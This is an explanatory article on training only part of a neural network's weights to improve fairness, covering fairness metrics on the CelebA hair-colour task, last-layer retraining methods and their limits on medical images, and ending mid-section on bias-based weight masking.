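# Training Only Some of a Model's Weights for Fairness: What It Does to Fairness and Accuracy

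## What it means to train only some weights for fairness

Fairness in machine learning is the study of models that work worse for some groups of people than for others, and of ways to correct them. A model here is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights so that the model's outputs match the labels on a collection of examples. Parraga, More and colleagues (2022), in *Debiasing Methods for Fairer Neural Models in Vision and Language Research*, surveyed 95 ways of correcting neural networks and traced most unfairness to the examples, because a network picks up whatever correlations they contain, including those with sex, race or age. One common remedy is to add a measure of unfairness to the quantity that training minimises.

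Anyone who applies that remedy has to decide how much of the model to change. Training can adjust every weight, of which current networks have millions or billions, or it can adjust a few and freeze the rest, leaving them unchanged. Freezing weights saves computation. Researchers disagree about whether it reduces fairness or accuracy, and some report gains in both.

### The hair-colour task

Much of this research uses the same test case, which is predicting from a photograph in the CelebA dataset whether a person has blond hair. CelebA was released with *Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild* (2014) and contains 202,599 photographs of 10,177 celebrities, with 40 yes-or-no labels per photograph, according to *A Survey of Deep Facial Attribute Analysis* (2018). The sensitive attribute, whose groups the model ought to treat alike, is sex, which CelebA records as male or not male. Of the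 162,770 training photographs, 22,880 show blond women and only 1,387 (0.85%) show blond men. A model can therefore keep its average error low by treating a male face as evidence against blond hair.

Networks do learn this shortcut. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, in the ordinary way, which minimises average error and has no fairness objective. On new photographs, it was right 94.8% of the time overall but 41.1% of the time on blond men. On the training photographs, it was right almost every time, including on blond men.

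Guessing hair color stands in for tasks where mistakes do more harm, such as medical diagnosis or credit scoring. It is popular because the data comes with both labels and the groups are very uneven in size. Paid annotators supplied the labels, and *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), which still uses the task, notes that the labels are known to be inconsistent and partly inaccurate. Some of the apparent errors on blond men may therefore be the annotators' mistakes.

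### Encoder and head

We can divide the network into two parts. The encoder, $\phi$, turns a photograph $x$ into a list of numbers, the representation $z=\phi(x)$. The head, $h$, turns the representation into a prediction, so the whole model is $h(\phi(x))$. *Learning to Split for Automatic Bias Detection* (2022) describes a ResNet set-up for the hair task in which the representation has 2,048 numbers and the head is a single 2,048-by-2 linear layer. The head computes one weighted sum of the 2,048 numbers for "blond" and another for "not blond", and a final step converts the two sums into probabilities.

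This head has about 4,100 weights, while the encoder of a ResNet-50 has about 23.5 million. A linear head can only give more or less weight to what the encoder has already computed. A new head can rely on information about hair if the 2,048 numbers carry it clearly, but no head can recover that information if the encoder has discarded it.

### Three measures of unequal treatment

Write $Y=1$ if the person is blond, $\hat Y=1$ if the model predicts blond, and $A$ for sex, with values $m$ and $w$. The demographic parity gap compares how often the model gives the positive answer to each sex:

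$$\text{DP gap}=\left|P(\hat Y=1\mid A=m)-P(\hat Y=1\mid A=w)\right|$$

The equalised odds gap makes the same comparison separately among people who are blond and people who are not, and keeps the larger difference:

$$\text{EO gap}=\max_{y\in\{0,1\}}\left|P(\hat Y=1\mid A=m,Y=y)-P(\hat Y=1\mid A=w,Y=y)\right|$$

Worst-group accuracy looks at the four pairings of sex and hair colour and reports the lowest accuracy among them:

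$$\text{worst-group accuracy}=\min_{a,y}P(\hat Y=y\mid A=a,Y=y)$$

All three can be computed from the small table below. Its group sizes are those of the CelebA test set, as listed in *Last-Layer Fairness Fine-tuning is Simple and Effective for Neural Networks* (Mao, Deng and colleagues, 2023). The predictions are made up, but they reproduce the two accuracies that Sagawa and colleagues measured, 94.8% overall and 41.1% on blond men.

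| Group | Photographs | Predicted blond | Predicted not blond | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blond men | 180 | 74 | 106 | 41.1% |
| Blond women | 2,480 | 2,108 | 372 | 85.0% |
| Other men | 7,535 | 75 | 7,460 | 99.0% |
| Other women | 9,767 | 488 | 9,279 | 95.0% |

The model predicts "blond" for 149 of 7,715 men (1.9%) and 2,596 of 12,247 women (21.2%), so the demographic parity gap is 0.193. It correctly identifies 41.1% of blond men and 85.0% of blond women, a difference of 0.439. It wrongly predicts "blond" for 1.0% of non-blond men and 5.0% of non-blond women, a difference of 0.040. The equalised odds gap is the larger of these two differences, 0.439. Worst-group accuracy is 41.1%, the accuracy for blond men.

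A model that classified every photograph correctly would have an equalised odds gap of zero and a worst-group accuracy of 100%, but its demographic parity gap would still be 0.179, because 2.3% of these men and 20.2% of these women are blond. By that measure, the perfect model is barely better than the bad one. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, made this objection in general form and proposed equalised odds as the replacement. Mao and colleagues leave demographic parity out of their experiments for much the same reason. The measure is still of some use where the labels themselves are suspect. If past loan officers discriminated, a model that matches their decisions perfectly will repeat that discrimination. Han, Chi and colleagues (2023), in *FFB*, a large benchmark of fairness methods, acknowledge that accuracy is a doubtful measure when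 the labels are biased.

A model that always answers "not blond" fails in the opposite way. Both of its gaps are zero and its average accuracy is 86.7%, but it is useless. A gap therefore means little without a measure of utility, which is how well the model does its main job. Worst-group accuracy reveals this failure because the useless model scores zero, but in CelebA it is measured on only 180 photographs. At an accuracy near 41%, chance alone gives a 95% interval of about seven points either way, so a two-point lead on one trained model is weak evidence of a real improvement.

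Papers also differ in how they compute the equalised odds gap. *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (Madras, Creager and colleagues, 2018) adds the two differences, while Mao and colleagues take the larger. Adding them would give 0.479 instead of 0.439 for the table above.

### The objective, and what freezing does to it

The usual recipe, which *FAIRER* (2023) gives in this form, trains the model to minimise a weighted sum:

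$$J(\theta)=L_{\text{task}}(\theta)+\lambda\,L_{\text{fair}}(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ is the set of all the weights, $L_{\text{task}}$ is the ordinary prediction loss, $L_{\text{fair}}$ is the fairness objective, and $\lambda$ sets how much fairness counts. The gaps defined above cannot serve directly as $L_{\text{fair}}$ because they depend on yes-or-no predictions. These predictions change only when a probability crosses the threshold, so the gaps give gradient descent no useful gradient. The standard fix is to replace each prediction with the model's probability. For example, *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) penalises the difference between groups in mean predicted probability, computed on each small batch of training data.

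The effect of a fairness penalty depends on its exact formula and on the data. Cherepanova, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks*, and Mao and colleagues after them, print an equalised odds penalty that divides missed blonds by the number of all men or all women. Equalised odds itself divides by the number of blond men or blond women. With the printed formula, the misses in the table above come to 1.4% of men and 3.0% of women. Women therefore appear worse off, and training can reduce the penalty by making the model miss more blond men. On group-balanced data, with equally many photographs from all four groups, this problem disappears and the printed penalty is half the sum of the two true differences.

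Raising $\lambda$ usually improves fairness but lowers utility. Han and colleagues found this pattern for most methods across 45,079 experiments. The exception was adversarial debiasing, which trains a second network to predict the sensitive attribute and trains the main model to make that prediction fail. Its results varied with no clear relation to $\lambda$. Plotting the best utility reachable at each level of fairness gives a trade-off curve, and comparing whole curves is safer than comparing two models that used different values of $\lambda$.

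To freeze part of the model, split the weights into those that may move, $\theta_S$, and those that stay at their old values, $\theta_F^{0}$. The objective keeps its form. Training only searches a smaller space:

$$\min_{\theta_S}\;J(\theta_S,\theta_F^{0})\qquad\text{in place of}\qquad\min_{\theta_S,\theta_F}\;J(\theta_S,\theta_F)$$

The training code multiplies the gradient at every step by an update mask, a list with a one for each weight that may change and a zero for each that may not. When the whole encoder is frozen, each photograph's representation never changes, so a computer can calculate all the representations once and store them. This leaves a small problem with 2,048 inputs.

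Researchers have chosen the movable weights in several ways:

- They retrain the head alone. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, fit a new last layer on held-out, group-balanced data, and Mao and colleagues add a fairness penalty to that step.
- They score every weight and change the ones most responsible for bias. Yan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SWiFT*, estimate how much each weight contributes to unequal error rates and how much to correct diagnosis, then allow large updates where the first dominates. Their mask is graded, with values between zero and one. Earlier masks were all-or-nothing and needed a tuned cut-off.
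- They pick a kind of weight, such as the additive offsets in each layer or the weights of the normalisation steps, wherever it occurs in the network.
- They freeze the entire model and add small modules. An adapter is a small trainable block placed between existing layers. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, adds to a frozen weight matrix a correction that is the product of two thin matrices. A recent case is *FairLLaVA* (2026), which fine-tunes a medical vision-language assistant along these lines with separate penalty weights for race, age and gender.
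- They reserve certain layers for fairness from the start, so that the fairness objective trains those layers and the task loss trains the others.

### Why a restricted method should lose, and how it can win

Every setting of the weights that a restricted method can reach is also open to a method with all weights free. It follows at once that

$$\min_{\theta_S}J(\theta_S,\theta_F^{0})\;\ge\;\min_{\theta_S,\theta_F}J(\theta_S,\theta_F)$$

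With the same training data, objective and $\lambda$, freezing weights never improves the best attainable value of the objective. Likewise, for any permitted fairness gap on the training data, the best utility attainable by training all the weights is at least as good as the best attainable with some of them frozen.

The inequality needs qualifying for two of the methods listed above. An adapter adds weights that the original model did not have, so it should be compared with full training of the enlarged model. LoRA doesn't need this adjustment, because its correction can be folded back into the original matrix. A graded mask with no zeros still lets every weight change, so any benefit must come from changing the path that training takes through the same space of weights.

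The inequality applies only to training data, where training the whole network usually leaves no room for improvement. When Mao and colleagues trained a whole network with an equalised odds penalty, it reached the best possible scores on the training photographs, with an accuracy of 1.000 and a gap of 0.000. On the test photographs, its accuracy was 0.914 and its gap was 0.499. A method that trains only some of the weights can therefore still do better on test data, and this can happen in four ways.

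A model with only some of its weights trained may behave better on new data. Cherepanova and colleagues point out that a network which fits every training example has perfect accuracy in every group, so the training data can no longer be used to measure its bias, and a fairness penalty has nothing to correct. A model that cannot fit every example still shows some unfairness on the training data, which the penalty can reduce. Sagawa and colleagues trained all the weights to minimise the loss of the worst-off group. When training ran to the end, worst-group accuracy was 100% on the training photographs but 41.1% on the test photographs. When they stopped training early, it was 85.1% on the training photographs and 88.3% on the test photographs. This supports the idea behind freezing, but it also shows that early stopping is an alternative, since it too limits how closely a model fits its training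 data.

Training only some weights may preserve more of what the model already knew, because training on a small new dataset can overwrite abilities that the training objective does not cover. *TabTune* (2025), which presents a software library for models that make predictions from tables, reports a possible example, though without any fairness objective. One model, OrionBix, had an accuracy of 0.618 after full fine-tuning, while a parameter-efficient variant, which trains few weights, kept it at about 0.87. But the gap in error rates between groups was smaller after full fine-tuning, 0.18 against roughly 0.27, which suggests that freezing weights can preserve existing bias as well as existing abilities. The training procedures also differed in other ways, so the number of weights trained is not the only possible cause of these differences.

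Training only some weights may make optimisation easier. The inequality compares the best attainable values, but gradient descent on a deep network is not guaranteed to find them. Fitting a linear head to fixed representations amounts to logistic regression, as Kirichenko and colleagues note, and that problem has no local minima worse than the global one. A gap penalty generally removes this property, but the problem stays small. Han and colleagues found that on image and tabular data, fairness measures vary more across repeated training runs than utility does, so a steadier procedure would be useful.

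The restricted method may also do better because it was trained on different data or with a different objective, which makes the comparison unfair. This possibility needs the most attention. Kirichenko and colleagues retrain on group-balanced data, and Yan and colleagues balance their fine-tuning data as well. Mao and colleagues use 1,569 photographs from each group, which is the total number of photographs of blond men outside the test set. If the fully trained model does not get the same photographs in the same proportions, its worse result is little evidence about the effect of freezing weights.

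The later sections test which of these four routes the published gains actually took.

### A fair prediction and a fair representation

This literature mixes two aims. One is to make a particular model's predictions fair on a particular task, such as classifying hair colour. The other is to make a representation fair for any later use, including uses its maker does not know about.

Madras and colleagues state the broader aim through a story about a data owner who sells representations to other firms. Some of the buyers care only about accuracy, and some may want to discriminate. The owner cannot supervise the heads that buyers will fit, so the protection has to sit in the representation. Let $Z_m$ and $Z_w$ be the distributions of representations for men and for women, and let $\Delta^*(Z_m,Z_w)$ be the largest difference in the rate of "yes" answers that any yes-or-no function of the representation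 could produce between them. Then for every head $g$ that anyone might fit,

$$\text{DP gap}(g)\;\le\;\Delta^*(Z_m,Z_w)$$

This holds by definition, since $g$ is itself one of those functions. The hard part is making the right-hand side small. Madras and colleagues train the encoder against an adversary, a network trained to predict sex from the representation, and use the adversary's success as an estimate of $\Delta^*$. If the adversary is weak, the estimate is too low, and a determined buyer could be more unfair than it indicates.

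Retraining the head does not help with this broader aim, because it leaves the 2,048 numbers and $\Delta^*$ unchanged. A bank or an advertiser who received the frozen encoder could still train its own head to separate men from women as accurately as before. This is not a problem for someone who only wants fair hair-colour predictions.

The broader aim of protecting later uses limits accuracy on the narrow task of predicting hair colour. A perfect hair-colour model has a demographic parity gap of 0.179 on the CelebA test set, so any representation that supports one must have a $\Delta^*$ of at least 0.179. Reducing $\Delta^*$ to zero makes perfect prediction impossible. Madras and colleagues also give a version for equalised odds, which avoids the conflict because it compares men and women of the same hair colour, but its guarantee covers only error rates on hair colour, not on other labels.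 Comparing a retrained head with a retrained encoder on hair colour alone doesn't measure the protection for later uses that training the encoder was meant to provide.

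## The case for retraining only the last layer

Interest in retraining only the last layer grew out of a 2021 report by Cherepanova and colleagues that large networks trained with a fairness penalty looked fair on their training data but not on new data. They fine-tuned every weight of DenseNet-121, an image network, to detect five conditions in chest X-rays from CheXpert, a public dataset. They wanted the model to work equally well for men and women, and measured this by AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random patient with a condition above a random patient without it. They tried three penalties, one each on the difference between the sexes in average loss, error rates (equalised odds) and the rate of positive predictions.

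On the training images, the AUC gap between the sexes, averaged over the five conditions, was 0.002 with no penalty, so a penalty had almost nothing to correct. It was 0.004 or less with every penalty. On the test images, the gap was 0.047 with no penalty, 0.087 with the equalised odds penalty and 0.076 with the penalty on positive predictions. Only the penalty on average loss narrowed it, to 0.028. That penalty helped most for consolidation, but the gaps between age groups widened for that condition.

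The test set contains only 234 X-rays, so these gaps are noisy. The researchers also held back about 44,700 images for validation, and on those the gap was 0.007 both with no penalty and with the equalised odds penalty. It is safer to conclude that the penalties had almost no effect on new images than that they did harm.

The evidence from face recognition is clearer. The researchers trained a ResNet-152 to separate different people's faces in its representation, and required a wider separation for women, whom it recognised less well. The accuracy gap between men and women shrank from 6.3 to 1.4 points on new photographs of people in the training data, but the gap grew from 4.2 to 8.1 points on photographs of other people.

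They also tried computing the penalty on held-out X-rays while still training every weight. The test gap was larger than with no penalty in all three cases, and they suspect that the network had overfitted the held-out images as well. But the AUC gap did not shrink on the held-out images either, so the penalties may be partly to blame, because they measure something other than AUC. There is still no standard, widely accepted method for fairness-constrained training, according to *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks*, which compares algorithms on US census data.

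### What a biased network has already learned

If a network overfits a fairness penalty because it has millions of adjustable weights, one remedy is to adjust only a few thousand. This can work only if the frozen weights already extract the right information. Kirichenko and colleagues argued that they usually do. In their account, ordinary training learns both the features that matter for the task (core features) and misleading ones that happen to correlate with the label (spurious features), and the damage occurs because the last layer gives the spurious features too much weight.

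Their main evidence comes from Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs pasted onto backgrounds of land or water. In the training data, 95% of the birds appear on the matching background. A ResNet-50 trained on these images had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8%. When the researchers replaced the test backgrounds with plain grey, without retraining the network, its worst-group accuracy rose to 93.7%. A network trained on data with no link between bird and background scored 94.7% on the same grey images. Even a network trained only on birds with matching backgrounds scored 94% on them, although it scored only 38.4% on ordinary test images.

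These networks started from weights trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, so they may have learned some features of birds before training on the biased data. To test the idea without that advantage, the researchers stacked two small images, with a handwritten 0 or 1 on top and a harder image to classify below. When the upper digit predicted the label perfectly in training, the network ignored the lower image and scored 0% in its worst group. A logistic regression fitted to its representation could still classify the lower image well if it showed another digit or a piece of clothing, but not if it was a photograph of a car or truck. Ordinary training can therefore fail to learn the core feature when the shortcut is perfectly reliable and much simpler. In CelebA the shortcut is not perfectly reliable, since the training data contain 1,387 blond men.

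Deep feature reweighting follows from this argument. It trains the whole network as usual, discards the head, and fits a new one by logistic regression on held-out data with equally many examples from every group. The CelebA validation set has 182 blond men, the smallest of its four groups, so a balanced set holds 728 photographs. The representation has 2,048 numbers, so the head has more weights than examples and can easily overfit. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore add a penalty on the absolute size of the weights, which sets many of them to exactly zero. They also repeat the fit on ten random balanced subsets and average the weights. They tune only the strength of the penalty.

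The table compares their results with ordinary training and with Sagawa and colleagues' Group DRO, which trains every weight to reduce the worst-off group's loss. In CivilComments, the task is to detect toxic online comments, and the groups depend on which identities a comment mentions. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, and the shortcut is the presence of words such as "never". Each cell gives worst-group accuracy, then mean accuracy, in per cent.

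| Dataset | Ordinary training | New last layer | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 46.9 / 95.3 | 88.3 / 91.3 | 88.9 / 92.9 |
| Waterbirds | 74.9 / 98.1 | 92.9 / 94.2 | 91.4 / 93.5 |
| CivilComments | 55.6 / 92.1 | 70.1 / 87.2 | 69.9 / 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | 65.9 / 82.8 | 74.7 / 82.1 | 77.7 / 81.4 |

On CelebA, retraining the last layer raised worst-group accuracy by 41 points and lowered mean accuracy by four. Its accuracy on blond men differed from Group DRO's by 0.6 points, which could easily be chance. Group DRO's mean accuracy was 1.6 points higher, but it needs sex labels for all 162,770 training photographs, while deep feature reweighting needs them only for the validation set.

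### Adding a fairness penalty to the new head

Deep feature reweighting has no explicit fairness objective. Mao and colleagues added one to address the overfitting that Cherepanova and colleagues had found.

Researchers first checked whether a biased network contains usable information about hair. They cut the hair out of 29,300 CelebA training photographs and placed it on a grey background, then fitted a new last layer on 428 of these images, 107 from each group, and tested it on the rest. A network trained on the original, unbalanced photographs had a worst-group accuracy of 26.8% on the ordinary test set with its original last layer. With the new last layer, it reached 86.3% on the hair-only images. A network trained on a balanced sample reached only 82.7% on the same hair-only test, probably because the balanced sample was much smaller.

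This supports the claim that the network encodes the information, but part of the score may reflect memory, because the hair came from photographs on which the encoder had already trained. A haircut can also indicate a person's sex without the face, so the probe does not fully separate the two features.

The method itself has two steps. The first trains a ResNet-18 in the ordinary way. The second freezes everything except the last layer, replaces that layer with a new one, and trains it on balanced data with a fairness objective. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, of which this head accounts for roughly a thousand. Mao and colleagues tried three objectives. Write $p_i$ for the predicted probability that person $i$ is blond, $y_i$ for the label (1 for blond), and $n_m$ and $n_w$ for the numbers of men and women. The equalised odds objective is

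$$L+\alpha\left(\left|\frac{\sum_{i\in m}p_i(1-y_i)}{n_m}-\frac{\sum_{i\in w}p_i(1-y_i)}{n_w}\right|+\left|\frac{\sum_{i\in m}(1-p_i)y_i}{n_m}-\frac{\sum_{i\in w}(1-p_i)y_i}{n_w}\right|\right)$$

where $L$ is the prediction loss and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the penalty. The accuracy equality objective penalises the difference between the average losses on men and on women:

$$L+\alpha\left|L_m-L_w\right|$$

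The max-min objective drops the overall loss and minimises the largest of the four group losses:

$$\max_{a,y}L_{a,y}$$

The encoder had already trained on 1,387 of the 1,569 images of blond men in the balanced CelebA set. Kirichenko and colleagues found that held-out data work considerably better for refitting the head, so this design may understate what the method can do.

The results for equalised odds on CelebA are averages over twenty runs. The accuracy is a weighted one.

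| What was trained | Balanced data | Penalty | Test accuracy | Training gap | Test gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | no | yes | 0.914 | 0.000 | 0.499 |
| Last layer | no | no | 0.913 | 0.308 | 0.327 |
| Last layer | yes | no | 0.908 | 0.100 | 0.207 |
| Last layer | no | yes | 0.901 | 0.177 | 0.153 |
| Last layer | yes | yes | 0.892 | 0.031 | 0.107 |

The last layer retrained with both balancing and the penalty overfitted far less than the fully trained network. The test set has so few blond men that the results remain uncertain even after averaging over runs, but the difference of 0.39 between the two test gaps is much larger than that uncertainty.

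Balancing the photographs and adding the penalty each helped alone, and using both helped most. Mao and colleagues did not train the whole network on the balanced photographs, so the table does not show how much of the improvement comes from freezing the encoder.

The intermediate rows differ on UTKFace, a dataset of about 23,700 faces. The task is to tell whether a person is over 35, and sex is again the sensitive attribute. Full training with the equalised odds penalty had an accuracy of 0.804 and a gap of 0.141. A new last layer with neither balancing nor a penalty had an accuracy of 0.793 and a gap of 0.152, so freezing the encoder by itself improved neither accuracy nor the gap. Adding only the penalty reduced the gap to 0.140, and adding only balancing reduced it to 0.104. Adding both reduced the gap to 0.026 and accuracy to 0.781.

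Fairness rose on both datasets, while accuracy fell by about two points. Most of that loss came from the penalty, which lowered accuracy by 1.6 points on each dataset when added to a last layer trained on balanced data. Moving from full training to plain last-layer training lowered it by 0.1 points on CelebA and 1.1 points on UTKFace.

The size of the loss in accuracy also depends on how Mao and colleagues chose their settings. They picked the ones with the highest value of accuracy minus gap, which treats a point of fairness as worth a point of accuracy. Someone who cared more about accuracy could have stopped at balancing, which gave an accuracy of 0.908 and a gap of 0.207 on CelebA. Using separate probability cut-offs for men and women can also trade accuracy for a smaller gap, without retraining.

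The other two objectives gave similar results on CelebA. With accuracy equality, the difference in error rates between the sexes fell from 0.049 to 0.003, and accuracy fell from 0.914 to 0.900. With the max-min objective, worst-group accuracy rose from 39.3% to 80.3%, while overall accuracy fell by 1.2 points. On UTKFace, the max-min objective raised worst-group accuracy only from 71.0% to 74.5%, and overall accuracy fell by 2.6 points. The groups in UTKFace are much closer in size, so full training had already made the model more accurate on the worst group than it was on CelebA.

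### Other encoders and other layers

In an appendix, Mao and colleagues tested whether the encoder needs to be trained on the task. They took one trained only on ImageNet and fitted a last layer to predict hair colour. With balancing and the penalty, the gap was 0.062, smaller than with the CelebA-trained encoder, but accuracy was 0.841, five points lower. Most of the reduction in the gap came from balancing, which cut it from 0.412 to 0.114. On UTKFace, the ImageNet encoder gave a gap of 0.033 and an accuracy of 0.682, ten points below the encoder trained on that dataset. A general-purpose representation can evidently support fair predictions, but the resulting model is less accurate.

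Another experiment in the appendix is harder to reconcile with the paper's title, *Last-Layer Fairness Fine-tuning is Simple and Effective for Neural Networks*. A ResNet-18 has an input layer, four blocks of layers and a last layer. Mao and colleagues trained one of these parts at a time, with the others frozen, on the balanced CelebA photographs using the equalised odds penalty. The weight counts below are for a standard ResNet-18.

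| Part trained | Weights (approx.) | Test accuracy | Equalised odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input layer | 10,000 | 0.916 | 0.182 |
| Block 1 | 150,000 | 0.903 | 0.071 |
| Block 2 | 530,000 | 0.896 | 0.081 |
| Block 3 | 2,100,000 | 0.883 | 0.084 |
| Block 4 | 8,400,000 | 0.883 | 0.135 |
| Last layer | 1,000 | 0.863 | 0.109 |

Block 1, near the input, gave a smaller gap and higher accuracy than the last layer, which was the least accurate choice. The last layer's accuracy was also lower here than the 0.892 reported in the main comparison for what appears to be the same procedure, and the paper does not explain the difference.

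Training block 4 produced a gap of 0.135, much closer to the last layer's 0.109 than to the 0.499 of full training, even though the block holds three quarters of the network's weights. If overfitting due to the number of free weights were the main cause of unfairness on new data, block 4 should have done far worse. Retraining only the last layer still takes less computation.

### Retraining with fewer group labels

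Building a balanced set requires knowing the sensitive attribute of every candidate for inclusion, and organisations often lack that information or may not collect it. LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023), in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, tested last-layer retraining without it. On CelebA, retraining with equal numbers of blond and non-blond people, ignoring sex, gave a worst-group accuracy of 73.7%, compared with 41.9% with no balancing and 87.0% when all four combinations of hair colour and sex were balanced.

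To close the remaining gap, they proposed selective last-layer fine-tuning (SELF), which compares the fully trained network with a copy saved earlier in training. The earlier copy has mostly learned the simple patterns that hold for the large groups, so the two tend to disagree on unusual cases such as blond men. SELF selects the held-out examples on which the two networks' predicted probabilities differ most, obtains labels for only those examples, and fine-tunes the existing last layer on them. On CelebA it reached 83.9%, and on the other three datasets it came within three points of group-balanced retraining or slightly surpassed it. It needed labels for less than 3% of the held-out data.

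Automatic feature reweighting, which Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, keeps all the held-out examples but gives more weight to those that the first model got wrong. Example $i$ receives a weight proportional to

$$\beta_{y_i}\,e^{-\gamma\hat p_i}$$

where $\hat p_i$ is the probability that the first model gave to the correct answer, $\beta_{y_i}$ corrects for the size of the class, and $\gamma$ sets how strongly errors count. A further penalty keeps the new head close to the old one. Worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 82.0%, against 88.3% for deep feature reweighting, with the same mean accuracy of 91.3%.

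Qiu and colleagues traced the shortfall to another group on which the first model also did badly. That group is 14 times as large as the group of blond men, so it gets most of the extra weight. The researchers also trained a neural network to find a better weighting from the first model's predictions and the labels, but it could not balance the groups either.

Both methods still use some examples with known groups to choose their settings. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) later attributed the gains from last-layer retraining methods, including automatic feature reweighting, mainly to better group balance in the retraining data.

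### The objection from medical images

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tried deep feature reweighting on classifying photographs of skin lesions as malignant or benign. Nearly half of the benign photographs show a coloured patch on the skin, and none of the malignant ones do, so a model can use the patch as a sign that a lesion is benign. To test for this, the researchers pasted patches onto 60 malignant validation images and 479 malignant test images. They then retrained the last layer of a ResNet-50 on balanced validation data. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

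| Group | Ordinary training | New last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3 | 77.7 |
| Benign, patch | 100.0 | 95.8 |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4 | 85.8 |
| Malignant, patch | 65.0 | 98.6 |
| All images | 90.1 | 87.4 |

Le and colleagues define the worst group as the one with the lowest accuracy before retraining, malignant lesions without a patch, and report that its accuracy rose from 64.4% to 85.8%. By the usual definition, the worst group after retraining is the one with the lowest accuracy at that point, benign lesions without a patch, so worst-group accuracy rose only to 77.7%. Accuracy for that benign group had been 94.3% before retraining. In a clinic, this drop would mean many more healthy people sent for further examination, though fewer cancers would be missed.

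Before retraining, pasted patches made almost no difference to accuracy on malignant lesions, as expected of a model that ignores patches. After retraining, accuracy on these lesions was 13 points higher when a patch was present. The new last layer may have learned to treat traces of the pasting as a sign of cancer. Balancing the groups would not prevent this, because only malignant images contained pasted patches. If so, the model learned a new shortcut from the retraining data, and this is partly a flaw in how the test was built.

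Le and colleagues also examined heat maps of the image regions that drive a prediction. Retraining moved the emphasis towards the lesion, but in some images the patch still contributed. Some of the individual numbers in the representation responded only to lesions, some only to patches or other irrelevant areas, and some to both. The new head kept some of those that responded to both.

A linear head can sometimes separate the lesion from the patch even when one number mixes them. If another number measures the patch alone, the head can subtract it from the number that measures lesion plus patch. But some of the mixed numbers that Le and colleagues display respond to the lesion when there is no patch and to the patch when there is one. When an image has a patch, no weighting can recover the lesion from such a number, so the head has to get that information from other parts of the representation.

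The researchers offer two possible causes, a poor method of fitting the head and a representation that never learned the lesion well enough. There is newer evidence for each. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, show that the usual way of fitting a head favours some features for reasons unrelated to the task. Logistic regression commonly includes a penalty $\tau\lVert w\rVert^2$ on the size of the weights. A feature that varies widely across images needs only a small weight to change the prediction, so relying on it is cheap. If $\lambda_j$ is the variance of the representation along direction $j$, and $v_j$ is the weight on that direction after rescaling it to unit variance, the penalty equals

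$$\tau\sum_j\frac{v_j^2}{\lambda_j}$$

Spurious features often lie along high-variance directions, which gives them an advantage when the head is fitted. Whitening removes this advantage by rescaling every direction to unit variance beforehand. Holstege and colleagues found that whitening can also improve deep feature reweighting, with the encoder still frozen.

Other results suggest that the representation reaching the last layer is not always enough. In *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) observe that networks sometimes discard important attributes before the last layer. They kept the encoder frozen but fitted a head to selected features from all the layers, and worst-group accuracy improved significantly on several standard benchmarks.

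The most discouraging results for last-layer retraining come from Qiu and colleagues, who tried to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from two sources. The shortcut was the source of the image. Deep feature reweighting raised worst-group accuracy from 4.4% to 59.8% but lowered mean accuracy from 95.3% to 64.2%, which is not far above guessing on a yes-or-no question.

A flawed result counts against last-layer retraining only if training the encoder would have given a better one. Le and colleagues did not make that comparison on the skin images. On the chest X-rays, Qiu and colleagues quote a result for Just Train Twice, a method that retrains the entire network with extra weight on its earlier mistakes. It had the same mean accuracy as last-layer retraining, 64.2%, and a lower worst-group accuracy, 52.3%. Just Train Twice doesn't use group labels in training, so the comparison was uneven, but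 it shows that training the whole network can also give a poor result. Kirichenko and colleagues also cite follow-up work by Izmailov and others, who found across several problems that features from ordinary training are highly competitive with those from Group DRO.

This reply is weaker for medical images than for hair colour. In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, Müller and Berens (2026) trained encoders on retinal scans and on chest X-rays, where the patient's sex was the shortcut. The best models were trained on rebalanced data with an objective that separates the disease from the shortcut in the representation. They relied less on the shortcut than models trained on rebalanced data alone. Müller and Berens did not test retraining the last layer, but their result suggests that balanced data do not make up for everything the representation lacks.

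## The case for finding and changing the weights that carry bias

If the encoder's features mix signs of a disease with the patient's sex or skin tone, training a new head is not enough, and retraining every weight risks overfitting. Several research teams have instead tried changing only the encoder weights that carry the bias. They claim that some weights matter a lot to the gap between patient groups and little to the task, so changing only those weights should make a model fairer with little loss of accuracy.

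These methods also use balanced data, a fairness objective or both, which could make a model fairer even if bias were not concentrated in particular weights. To support the claim that it is, studies also need to show that training the chosen weights works better than training an equal number picked at random.

### Scoring each weight in BMFT

*BMFT* (Xue, Yan and colleagues, 2024) used a ResNet-50 trained to recognise melanoma on 46,938 skin images. The sensitive attributes were skin tone and sex. The method, bias-based weight masking fine-tuning, needs a separate set of images with known diagnoses and groups, but not the original training data. Xue, Yan and colleagues had 9,925 such images and drew balanced subsets from them, with 4,024 images for skin tone and 9,084 for sex. Each subset has equal numbers of images from both groups and the same share of melanomas in each group.

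The scoring starts from a smooth measure of bias. Let $\bar p_{a,y}$ be the average predicted probability of the positive answer for people in group $a$ (0 or 1) whose true label is $y$. The measure is

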